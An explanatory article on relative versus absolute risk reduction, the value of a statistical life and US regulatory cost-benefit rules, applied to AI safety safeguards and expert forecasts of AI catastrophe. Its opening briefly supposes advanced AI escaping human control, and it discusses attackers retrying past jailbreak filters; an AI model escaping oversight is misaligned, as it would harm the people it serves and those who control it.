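# Relative and absolute risk reduction in cost-benefit cases for AI safety measures

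## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute cut in risk?

Relative risk reduction and absolute risk reduction are two measures of how much a precaution lowers the chance of a harm. The relative reduction is the fraction of the original risk that the precaution removes. The absolute reduction is the original risk minus the risk that remains. A precaution that lowers a risk from 0.2% to 0.1% gives a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

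Medical researchers have used both measures since at least the 1950s, and the same arithmetic applies to road safety, pollution control and counter-terrorism. In recent years, people have also applied it to artificial intelligence. Some researchers and officials fear that advanced AI systems could help people build biological weapons or could escape human control, killing millions of people or more. Safety measures include filters that block dangerous requests, tests before a system's release, and laws that require either. These measures cost money and can delay useful products. Judging whether they are worth it requires an estimate of the absolute reduction in risk, which for AI is usually much harder to obtain than the relative reduction.

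### Definitions

A safeguard here is any technical or legal measure meant to lower the chance or size of a harm. The baseline risk, *r*, is the probability of the harm over a stated period without the safeguard. The relative risk reduction, *f*, is the fraction of *r* that the safeguard removes. The remaining risk is (1 − *f*) × *r*, and the absolute risk reduction is *f* × *r*. Absolute reductions are measured in percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. A fall from 3% to 2% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of one third.

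"A 10% cut in risk" can mean a relative or an absolute cut, as Eevee and Thorstad (2023) point out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If the baseline risk is 80%, a relative cut of 10% leaves 72% and an absolute cut of 10 percentage points leaves 70%, so confusing them makes little difference. At a baseline of 20%, the relative cut leaves 18% and the absolute cut leaves 10%. At 2%, the relative cut leaves 1.8%, and the absolute cut is impossible because risk can't fall below zero. A reader who mistakes a relative figure for an absolute one overstates the benefit by a factor of 1/*r*, where *r* is the baseline risk. That factor is 10 at a baseline of 10%, and 10,000 at a baseline of 0.01%.

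The convention of using each measure for a different purpose came out of the argument over smoking. Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces it to a 1959 paper by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who recommended the relative measure for judging whether a link is causal and the absolute measure for judging how much it matters to public health. In one large study of American men from that period, lung cancer killed 104 smokers and 10 non-smokers per 100,000 in a year, while coronary artery disease killed 879 and 516. If smoking explains the whole gap for each disease, removing it would cut smokers' lung cancer deaths by about 90% and their coronary deaths by only about 41%, yet it would prevent 363 coronary deaths per 100,000 and only 94 lung cancer deaths. Poole thinks Cornfield was wrong to recommend the relative measure for judging causation, and suspects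 that the preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease.

Under current guidelines, medical trials should report both measures together, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for clinicians. Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo (2026), in *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, give the example of semaglutide, a diabetes drug. Over about 16 months, 4.8% of patients on a placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death, against 3.8% of patients on the drug, though the trial was too small to rule out chance. The relative reduction was roughly a fifth and the absolute reduction was one percentage point, so doctors would have to treat about 100 patients for that long to prevent one of these outcomes in one patient.

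Zaitoon and colleagues want to keep the relative figure because it tends to carry over better from one population to another, unless there is strong evidence that the treatment works differently in different groups. For an individual patient, they advise applying the relative effect from the trials to that patient's own baseline risk over a stated period. Weighing benefit against harm, however, requires absolute figures. Only absolute figures make plain how close the balance was in a trial of aspirin for people with diabetes, where serious vascular events fell by 1.1 percentage points and major bleeding rose by 0.9.

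### From a cut in risk to a sum of money

Cost-benefit analysis extends that kind of weighing to all of a measure's benefits and costs, expressed in money. When a benefit is uncertain, analysts use its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected value of minus $10,000, which is about the average result over many such gambles. Analysts convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, the total that many people would pay for small cuts in their own risk of death that together prevent one expected death.

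For a safeguard the calculation is short. Without it, the expected loss is *r* × loss. With it, the expected loss is (1 − *f*) × *r* × loss. The difference is what the safeguard is worth:

expected benefit = *f* × *r* × loss

An article in Slate on counterterrorism spending multiplies the same quantities: the probability of a successful attack, the losses from one, and the reduction in risk from security measures. Leaving out the probability is a known mistake in that field. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) reviews a decade in which the United States added more than a trillion dollars to its domestic security spending, and lists officials' habit of assessing relative rather than absolute risk among their errors.

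Suppose that a safeguard removes 20% of a risk, and that the harm, if it came, would cost $10 trillion.

| Baseline risk | Absolute reduction | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 percentage points | $200 billion |
| 1% | 0.2 percentage points | $20 billion |
| 0.01% | 0.002 percentage points | $200 million |

The safeguard works equally well in every row, but at a cost of $5 billion it would be well worth buying in the first two and a waste of money in the third. Because the formula multiplies its factors, an error in any one of them changes the benefit by the same proportion. Even if engineers knew *f* to the nearest percent, a thousandfold uncertainty in the baseline would leave the benefit uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

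The formula assumes that the loss is the same size with or without the safeguard, but some safeguards, such as vaccine stockpiles, mainly limit the damage. It also treats *f* as constant across baselines, which is a strong assumption for AI.

### What a test of an AI safeguard measures

Most tests of AI safeguards produce a number that looks like *f*. A team sends a model a set of dangerous requests, with and without a filter, and counts how many get a useful answer. If the filter stops 95% of the requests that would otherwise have succeeded, the developer can report a 95% reduction.

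That number describes the filter's effect on each attempt, but the risk depends on whether any attempt succeeds. If an attacker can try 50 times and, for simplicity, each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the attacker has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter has then removed only about 8% of the risk from this attacker, compared with 95% of the risk from someone who gives up after one refusal. The true relative reduction depends on the mix of attackers, which the test does not measure.

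A relative cut in laboratory success can also be larger than the resulting relative cut in real-world risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) about a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. The respondents predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A safeguard that undid the whole improvement would then cut laboratory success by 80% but the risk of an outbreak by only about half. These figures are forecasts, but a smaller cut in outbreak risk is plausible because laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs.

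Even a perfect estimate of *f* would not determine the baseline risk, *r*. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so *r* can't be calculated from past frequency and has to be estimated by judgment.

### How far apart the estimates are

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is, meaning an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. If AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

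In an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with the same threshold, estimates depended heavily on who answered. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, reports that superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 2.13% and domain experts put it at 12%. Discussion does not reliably close such gaps. In 2023 the institute had 22 people who disagreed work through the question together for weeks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" group ended with an estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the "skeptical" group ended with 0.12%.

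Estimates vary even more in larger samples. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses the probabilities that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 language models the same question, and their answers clustered around 10%. That agreement adds little evidence, because the models are probably reproducing published surveys of humans, as Kauk acknowledges.

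The table below applies the 20% safeguard to these baselines. Every row uses a loss of $10 trillion, which is far too low for the death of a tenth of humanity, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

| Who answered | Period | Baseline risk | Worth of a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts, slow progress | by 2030 | 0.08% | $1.6 billion |
| The same experts, rapid progress | by 2030 | 1% | $20 billion |
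| The same experts, slow progress | by 2100 | 2% | $40 billion |
| The same experts, rapid progress | by 2100 | 10% | $200 billion |
| Hadshar, 2022 superforecasters | by 2100 | 2.13% | $43 billion |
| Hadshar, 2022 domain experts | by 2100 | 12% | $240 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 skeptical group | by 2100 | 0.12% | $2.4 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 concerned group | by 2100 | 20% | $400 billion |
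| Kauk, median AI researcher | none stated | 5% | $100 billion |

Some of this spread is real disagreement. The 2023 survey gave researchers differently worded versions of the extinction question, one of them limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that every version had a median of 5% or 10%. The wording therefore explains little of the gap between a researcher who answers 0% and one who answers 70%.

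Definitions account for a good deal more of the variation in risk estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Informal figures are even looser. The survey lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts it at about 50%. The threshold of harm can matter most. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 1% to 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

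### Stating the period and the comparison

A baseline risk has no definite meaning unless its period is stated. The 2026 experts' figure for slow progress is 25 times higher by 2100 than by 2030 only because the period is longer, not because their opinion changed. Similarly, a risk of 1.25% a year, if it stayed constant, would come to a cumulative risk of about 12% over a decade. Cumulative risk is the probability that the harm occurs at least once during the whole period.

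The choice of baseline matters as much, because "without the safeguard" can describe several different worlds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Its baseline was a world in which companies and governments keep their existing precautions but add no new ones. The experts put the probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% in that world, and at 12% if organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. For harm from competition between AI developers or states, the figures were 16.6% and 7%. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which helps to explain why the numbers are so high. Both falls are about 9.5 percentage points, but the first removes some 44% of its baseline risk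 and the second some 58%. The study cautions against reading a large absolute fall as a sign that a problem is tractable, because a risk that starts higher has further to fall.

Forecasts about engineered epidemics show how the same set of numbers can make a cut in risk look larger or smaller, depending on the comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if AI companies also defended their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

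The package removes 0.85 percentage points of risk, which is 68% of the total risk with the new capability and no safeguards, and 89% of the risk that AI had added. Even with the safeguards, the risk is a third higher than the original 0.3%. The same experts said that the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which most of them did not expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. On the experts' own figures, any given relative cut then removed five times as many percentage points as before.

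## How do regulators put a price on a small cut in the chance of death?

Regulators convert an absolute reduction in risk into money by setting a price on each unit of risk removed. United States agencies have done this for decades, mostly for ordinary hazards such as road crashes, polluted air and dangerous consumer products. The calculations appear in regulatory impact analyses, the official studies of a proposed rule's costs, benefits and alternatives.

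Presidential orders require agencies to write these analyses. Ronald Reagan issued the first in 1981, and Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which remains in force, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*. Under Clinton's order, an agency may adopt a rule only if it has reasoned grounds to conclude that the benefits justify the costs. It should choose the option with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise.

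Traditionally, a rule needs a full analysis if its annual effect on the economy is at least $100 million. The Biden administration raised this threshold to $200 million, but President Trump has since repealed most of Biden's changes to regulatory review, according to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026). Courts also increasingly require regulators to weigh costs against benefits. Graham and Noe, who both worked in the White House office that reviews rules, cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good.

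Compliance is patchy. Only about half of the major rules that need an analysis come with estimates of both benefits and costs, and The Regulatory Review notes that agencies find benefits harder to estimate than costs. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting money values on some benefits.

### From deaths avoided to net benefits

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, reviews the analyses and publishes guidance on how to write them, *Circular No. A-4* (2023). Analysts start with the reason for regulating and the baseline, meaning the world without the rule. They then list alternatives, estimate the benefits and costs of each, and summarise the results.

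Suppose that 10 million people use a product, that it kills 3 in every 100,000 of them each year, and that a proposed design standard would lower this to 2 in 100,000. The number of deaths avoided is the absolute reduction multiplied by the number of people exposed:

1/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

Analysts multiply this by the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the VSL for transport rules at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The standard's yearly benefit is therefore $1.42 billion. The table compares this standard with one that removes the same fraction of a much smaller risk.

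| Yearly risk of death | Relative reduction | Deaths prevented among 10 million | Total value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 2 per 100,000 | one third | 100 | $1.42 billion | $142 |
| From 3 to 2 per 10 million | one third | 1 | $14.2 million | $1.42 |

The calculation uses only the absolute reduction. If each standard cost manufacturers $500 million a year, the one for the more dangerous product would have a net benefit of $920 million, and the one for the safer product would have a net cost of about $486 million.

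Net benefits are an absolute difference, and OMB warns analysts not to replace them with the ratio of benefits to costs. A rule that costs $1 million and brings $10 million in benefits has a ratio of 10, compared with less than 3 for the standard in the first row, but the rule leaves society only $9 million better off.

Regulators need to estimate the baseline risk as carefully as they set the price. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, urges agencies to base their analyses on the mean estimate of a risk. He complains that EPA and the Food and Drug Administration tend to report the upper bound without a matching lower bound. Using an upper bound five times the mean would overstate the benefit fivefold. When analysts cannot estimate the risk reduction, they can use break-even analysis to calculate how large it would have to be for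 the rule's benefits to equal its costs.

### Where the $14.2 million comes from

Safety has no direct market price, so economists infer one from choices that involve both money and risk. Most of the evidence comes from wages. Researchers compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, using statistical methods to separate the effect of danger from that of education, experience and other influences.

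Suppose they find that an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of being killed goes with $1,420 more in pay. Ten thousand workers who accept that trade receive $14.2 million between them, and on average one of them dies as a result. The VSL is the payment divided by the change in risk:

$1,420 ÷ 1/10,000 = $14.2 million

VSL estimates depend heavily on how well researchers measure the danger of each job. Viscusi, an economist who has estimated VSLs since the 1980s, considers a federal census of fatal injuries at work the best source of this data. Studies that used older risk data contain more measurement error. They are also affected by publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour some results over others. This bias may have inflated their VSLs by 70–80%. To Viscusi's knowledge, the Department of Transportation is the only agency that relies exclusively on wage studies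 using the census.

The alternative is to ask people directly, typically in a survey, how much they would pay to lower their yearly chance of death by something like 1 in 10,000. Surveys can cover hazards that have no counterpart in the labour market, including diseases that bring long suffering before death. One study that Viscusi co-wrote found that people would pay about 20% more to avoid a death from bladder cancer. He rejects survey evidence for ordinary fatal risks because he considers publication bias rampant there too.

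The Department of Transportation's VSL has risen from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, although the department has kept the same method since 2013. It updates the VSL for inflation and for growth in real incomes, since richer people will pay more for safety. The department assumes that a 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 1%, but the estimates Viscusi lists run from 0.25% to 1.4%, and he thinks an estimate below 1% may have better support for the United States.

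The 2003 version of Circular A-4 does not require a single VSL, so other agencies can use other values. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the circular cites a range of $1 million to $10 million. The upper end, in 2001 dollars, is roughly $16 million in 2023 prices.

The Department of Transportation (2013) acknowledged that the term "value of a statistical life" misleads both the public and decision-makers, because it refers to the value of reducing risk, not the value of life itself. A person who would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death has not agreed to die for $14.2 million. "Statistical" means that nobody can tell in advance which 100 of the 10 million users the standard will save, so the figure doesn't determine how much to spend on rescuing an identified person, such as a trapped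 miner. It also can't simply be scaled up to large risks, because the evidence comes from small ones. Few people could pay $1.42 million to remove a 10% chance of death.

### Which version of Circular A-4 is in force

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with a longer text, which began to apply in March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directed OMB to revoke the new text and reinstate the old one. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thinks the 2003 text still gives useful guidance, though he would have liked an updated one.

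The two versions differ most numerically in their discount rates. A discount rate converts future benefits and costs into present values by shrinking them a little for each year of delay. Under the 2003 text, agencies normally calculate results at both 3% and 7% a year, after inflation. The 7% rate reflects returns on private investment, and the 3% rate is close to what savers have earned on government bonds. The 2023 draft set a single default of 1.7%, and the final version raised it to 2.0%, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

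The choice of discount rate matters little for a rule that takes effect soon, but it can decide the outcome for one that prevents deaths decades from now. The table shows the present value of preventing 100 deaths, a benefit worth $1.42 billion at the time the deaths would have occurred.

| Discount rate | Deaths prevented in 30 years | Deaths prevented in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (2003 text) | $187 million | $1.6 million |
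| 3% (2003 text) | $585 million | $74 million |
| 2% (2023 text) | $784 million | $196 million |

If analysts also let the VSL grow with future incomes, they offset part of the discounting. Even so, the present value of a benefit a century away is about 120 times higher at a 2% discount rate than at 7%.

The 2003 text lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate for effects on future generations but doesn't fix that rate. Viscusi argued in an earlier article that discounting between generations should be no different from discounting within one. The 2023 revision instead used a schedule of rates that fall as the horizon lengthens. One justification for this is uncertainty about the right rate. If 1% and 7% are equally likely to be correct, averaging the two present values is equivalent to discounting at 3.9% for a benefit one year away, but at only 1.7% for a benefit 100 years away, because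 by then the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average. Cordes accepts that the literature offers some support for falling rates. But he worries that the exact schedule depends on what analysts assume about the uncertain rates, and he found little justification for the one OMB proposed.

The versions also treat benefits abroad differently. Under the 2003 text, the main analysis covers citizens and residents of the United States, and agencies report effects beyond its borders separately. The 2023 text kept the domestic focus for many rules but gave agencies more room to analyze effects globally. The difference is large for any harm that crosses borders. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a rule prevented 100 deaths spread evenly across the world's population, a purely domestic count would include about four of them.

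Cordes suggests a compromise in which analysts value foreign benefits at the amount Americans would pay to provide them. Research has found that this amount is above zero but below the value of the same benefit at home. Viscusi proposes that agencies always report the domestic figure and add the global one where it matters, partly because U.S. action may lead other countries to act in ways that benefit Americans.

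Besides reinstating the old circular, Executive Order 14192 requires an agency to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new rule's costs by eliminating existing costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this in effect replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs alone. That slightly overstates the change, since the benefit-cost test in Executive Order 12866 still applies, but a rule that passes that test must now meet the new requirement too. The $500 million product standard, for example, has net benefits of $920 million a year, but its agency would still have to eliminate $500 million of existing costs.

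### Whether age should change the price

United States agencies generally use one VSL for everyone, and attempts to vary it by age have not lasted. In its 2003 analysis of the Clear Skies clean-air plan, EPA applied a lower value to people over 65. After a public outcry, the White House told EPA to stop, according to an account published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation.

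In April 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for people under 18, to $26 million, for use in sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes when an assumption changes. At that value, a crib standard that prevented ten deaths would be worth $260 million instead of $130 million.

The commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. It gave several reasons in its Federal Register notice (2026). Other agencies use a uniform figure. The evidence for doubling came from only four survey-based studies, some of which surveyed parents in Milan and Orlando, and they concerned deaths from illness, not from faulty products. Under the multiplier, the value of protecting a person also fell by half on their eighteenth birthday. Finally, the commission feared that courts would strike down rules based on the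 higher figure, and that the figure would look like a way to inflate benefits. A federal appeals court had already faulted arithmetic mistakes in the commission's analysis of a window-covering rule in 2023.

The objections to the factor of two are convincing, but they don't show that parents value a child's safety no more than an adult's. A co-author of the research behind the guidance told the commission that it is uncertain how large any difference is and how it varies with a child's age. As the commission points out in its notice, it can still give priority to children by choosing which hazards to regulate.

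Another way to account for age is to value years of life instead of lives. For a person with 40 years left to live, dividing a VSL of $14.2 million by 40 gives $355,000 a year, so a measure that extends life by six months is worth about half of that. Viscusi accepts this method for very short extensions of life but objects to using it generally, because people's own valuations don't fall steadily as they have fewer years left. In the wage data, the VSL rises through early adulthood, peaks in middle age and then declines.

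### British practice and years of healthy life

British departments follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies and projects. Its standard discount rate is 3.5%. According to Cordes, the Treasury builds this from three assumptions instead of reading it off market interest rates. People discount the future by 1.5% a year for its own sake, incomes grow by 2% a year, and each 1% rise in income makes an extra pound worth 1% less to the person who receives it:

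1.5% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%

The Green Book has also set a lower discount rate of 1.5% for effects on health and life. This rate leaves out the income term, on the assumption that a year of life does not lose value as people grow richer.

Health services often set a limit on what they will pay for a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year in full health or a longer period in worse health. For many years the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which appraises treatments for the health service in England, generally judged a treatment good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. That is roughly a tenth of the $355,000 a year implied by the American transport figure. Most of the gap arises because a health service with a fixed budget must consider what else the money could buy for its patients, while a VSL reflects how much of their own income people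 would give up for safety.

Unlike a uniform VSL, a QALY threshold also favours patients with more healthy years ahead of them. Viscusi wants American regulators to reject QALYs because they give the most weight to the number of remaining years.

### Objections to the value of a statistical life

The most common objection is moral. Putting a money value on saved lives involves contested value judgments, and the Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that such values should not settle what regulators do, especially where Congress has put human life ahead of cost. Defenders reply that an agency's decisions imply a value even if it never states one. An agency that rejects the $500 million standard, knowing that it would prevent 100 deaths a year, has decided that preventing a death is not worth $5 million. Some trade-off is therefore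 unavoidable, but it doesn't follow that wages are the right basis for the price. OMB's guidance leaves room for such concerns by also requiring analysts to describe important effects that they cannot express in money.

Consent is a harder problem for estimates based on wages. A roofer who takes higher pay for dangerous work has, at least in principle, accepted the risk and is paid for it, while a family living downwind of a smelter has neither accepted the risk nor received anything for it. People may reasonably demand more protection from a risk that others impose on them, which wage data would not capture. Surveys could in principle measure the difference, though with the weaknesses that Viscusi describes.

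Richer people will pay more to reduce their risk of death, so if agencies used each group's own VSL, they would spend less to protect the poor. Using a uniform value prevents this within the United States. Viscusi reports that the average VSL is 1.9 times the value for workers at the tenth percentile of income, so a single figure already redistributes in their favour. He therefore opposed the 2023 circular's separate weights, which counted a dollar of benefit more heavily if it went to a household with below-median income. However, the uniform value helps poorer people only if someone else bears most of the cost. If a rule raises the price of a car by $500, a low-income buyer may be paying for more safety than they would have chosen.

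Regulators usually apply the uniform value only within their own country. In a 2022 analysis of the harm from carbon emissions, the EPA applied the American VSL to deaths in the United States and income-adjusted values to deaths elsewhere. The adjustment reflects the fact that people in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, but it also means that a death in a poor country counts for less than one in a rich country, which many people find unacceptable.

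Finally, the estimates may be wrong. Workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs or have few other jobs to choose from, and the estimates in older studies may be much too high. How much such errors matter depends on how close a decision is. If $14.2 million were too high by 75%, the correct figure would be about $8.1 million, and the product standard would still bring $810 million in benefits at a cost of $500 million.

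## When does the choice of measure change which safeguard is chosen?

Relative and absolute risk reduction rank safeguards in the same order when the safeguards address a single hazard and people agree on its baseline risk. If one safeguard removes 30% of the risk and another removes 20%, the first also removes more percentage points, because both percentages apply to the same baseline.

Road engineers can rank measures in this way. The U.S. Federal Highway Administration's briefing *Crash Modification Factors (CMFs)* lists the fraction of crashes that remains after each of several improvements. For crashes in which a vehicle runs off the road, the fraction is 0.70 for advance warning signs at curves, 0.98 for wider shoulders and 0.33 for flattening the curve. On a road with ten such crashes a year, the signs would prevent 3, the shoulders 0.2 and the flatter curve 6.7. On a road with one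 such crash a year, each measure would prevent a tenth as many, and the order would be the same.

When two safeguards against the same harm differ in cost, which one to buy can depend on the baseline risk. Suppose the harm would cost $10 trillion, and a $5 billion safeguard removes 20% of the risk while a $20 billion safeguard removes 30%. At a baseline of 10%, the more expensive safeguard has the larger net benefit, $280 billion against $195 billion. At a baseline of 1%, the cheaper one does, $15 billion against $10 billion. The order changes at a baseline of 1.5%, where removing the additional 10% of the risk is worth the $15 billion difference in cost.

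### Safeguards against different hazards

When safeguards address different hazards, relative and absolute risk reduction can rank them in opposite orders. Halving a 0.2% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, while cutting a 10% risk by 5% of its value lowers it by 0.5 points. The first safeguard's relative reduction is ten times larger, but if the two harms are equally bad, the second safeguard is worth five times as much. Absolute reductions are enough to compare the safeguards only if the harms are equally bad. If the rarer harm would do ten times the damage, the first safeguard would be worth twice as much as the second.

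Doctors face the same problem when they decide whom to treat. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use the example of drugs that lower blood pressure. Over five years, the drugs cut the risk of stroke by 40% in each of two groups of patients, from 20% to 12% in the higher-risk group and from 1.5% to 0.9% in the lower-risk group. A clinic with enough of the drug for 1,000 people would prevent about 80 strokes if it treated the higher-risk group, or about 6 if it treated the lower-risk group.

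The two groups look identical on the relative scale. Andersen (2021) points out in *Absolute vs. relative effects* that this problem arises whenever a treatment works and the groups start from different risks. Andersen looked at 28 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had a yes-or-no main outcome and compared subgroups. Seventeen compared them on a relative scale and nine on an absolute one. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* considers the absolute scale more suitable for deciding where to send treatments.

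In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to threats to humanity. Ord proposes funding work on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk, provided that the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. Tractability here is roughly the relative risk reduction that a given sum of money buys. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability, despite admitting that it is a key parameter.

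How much that omission matters depends on how far apart the baselines are. In the critique's example, rogue AI has a 1 in 6 chance of causing human extinction and an asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Eliminating the first risk would be worth about 17,000 times as much as eliminating the second. An AI safeguard would match a perfect asteroid defence if it removed 0.006% of the AI risk, so only an enormous difference in tractability could reverse the order. For two hazards with baselines of 3% and 1%, a threefold difference in tractability would cancel the gap.

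For harms as final as extinction, equal absolute cuts in risk aren't quite equal in value, because humanity has to survive every hazard. If two independent hazards have probabilities of 20% and 1%, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.99, or 79.2%. Cutting the larger hazard by one percentage point raises this chance by 0.99 points, while cutting the smaller one by the same amount raises it by only 0.80 points, because the 20% risk from the larger hazard remains. So the same cut is worth about 24% more against the larger hazard. With hazards of 2% and 1%, the difference is only about 1%.

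### Safeguards that add to one another

A safeguard's absolute value also depends on what is already in place. Suppose the risk is 10% and two safeguards each halve whatever risk remains. Whichever is installed first lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, to 5%, and the other lowers it by 2.5 points, to 2.5%. Together they lower it by 7.5 points, less than the 10 points you would get by adding the effect each has alone.

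Statisticians would say that these safeguards interact on the absolute scale but not on the relative one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formulas for two treatments. The relative test multiplies the risk with both treatments by the risk with neither, then divides by the product of the risks with each one alone. Here the result is (2.5 × 10) ÷ (5 × 5) = 1, which means no interaction. The absolute test adds the risk with both treatments to the risk with neither, then subtracts the risks with each one alone. Here the result is 2.5 + 10 − 5 − 5 = 2.5 points, where zero would mean no interaction. The two safeguards together therefore reduce risk by 2.5 points less than the sum of their separate reductions.

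Two road safety measures that each cut crashes by 20% do not cut them by 40% together, according to *Estimating Combined Effect of Multiple Treatments*, a set of training slides for road engineers from the CMF Clearinghouse. Engineers typically multiply the fractions that remain, and 0.8 × 0.8 leaves 64% of crashes, a reduction of 36%. According to FHWA, the standard manual recommends multiplying no more than three measures together, and being cautious when they target the same type of crash, as chevrons and wider shoulders on a curve do, because multiplying can then overstate the benefit.

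*Applying Multiple CMFs*, part of the Texas transport department's manual, notes that the error can also run the other way. Two safeguards that address entirely separate causes of harm prevent different cases. If two causes each account for half of a 10% risk, and each safeguard eliminates one cause, then each cuts the risk by 5 percentage points and none remains.

#### Sharing the credit

Since the order of installation is often arbitrary, one way to share credit is to average each safeguard's risk reduction over every possible order. Economists call this average the Shapley value. If two safeguards each halve a 10% risk, the first one installed removes 5 percentage points and the second removes 2.5, so each is credited with 3.75. If one safeguard instead cuts the risk by 50% and the other by 20%, together they remove 6 points. The stronger one removes 5 points if it comes first and 4 if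 it comes second, so its share is 4.5 and the weaker one's is 1.5.

These shares suit a report on past achievements, but they are a poor guide to what to buy. With a loss of $10 trillion, each percentage point of risk is worth $100 billion. If each of the two halving safeguards costs $300 billion, its Shapley share of $375 billion makes it look like a good purchase. But a buyer who already has one would gain only $250 billion from the other. Buying both gives a net benefit of $150 billion, compared with $200 billion for buying only one. The value of a purchase depends on how much risk the safeguard would remove given everything else that will be in place.

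This also means that a published absolute figure can go out of date even if the safeguard doesn't change. A filter that cut risk by 5 percentage points when it was the only protection cuts it by 2.5 once a company adds a second, equally effective safeguard. Its relative reduction stays at 50% if the two are independent.

#### Safeguards that fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. The table shows what a second safeguard adds to the first when each alone fails to prevent the harm half the time.

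| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Risk that remains, from 10% | Points saved by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (they never fail together) | 0% | 5 |
| 50% (independent) | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4% | 1 |
| 100% (they always fail together) | 5% | 0 |

Testing the second safeguard on its own would give the same 50% in every row, so overlap can reverse a ranking based on separate tests. Once the first safeguard is in place, a candidate that halves the risk by itself adds nothing if it fails whenever the first one does. A candidate that removes only 20% of the risk but fails independently of the first lowers the risk by another percentage point.

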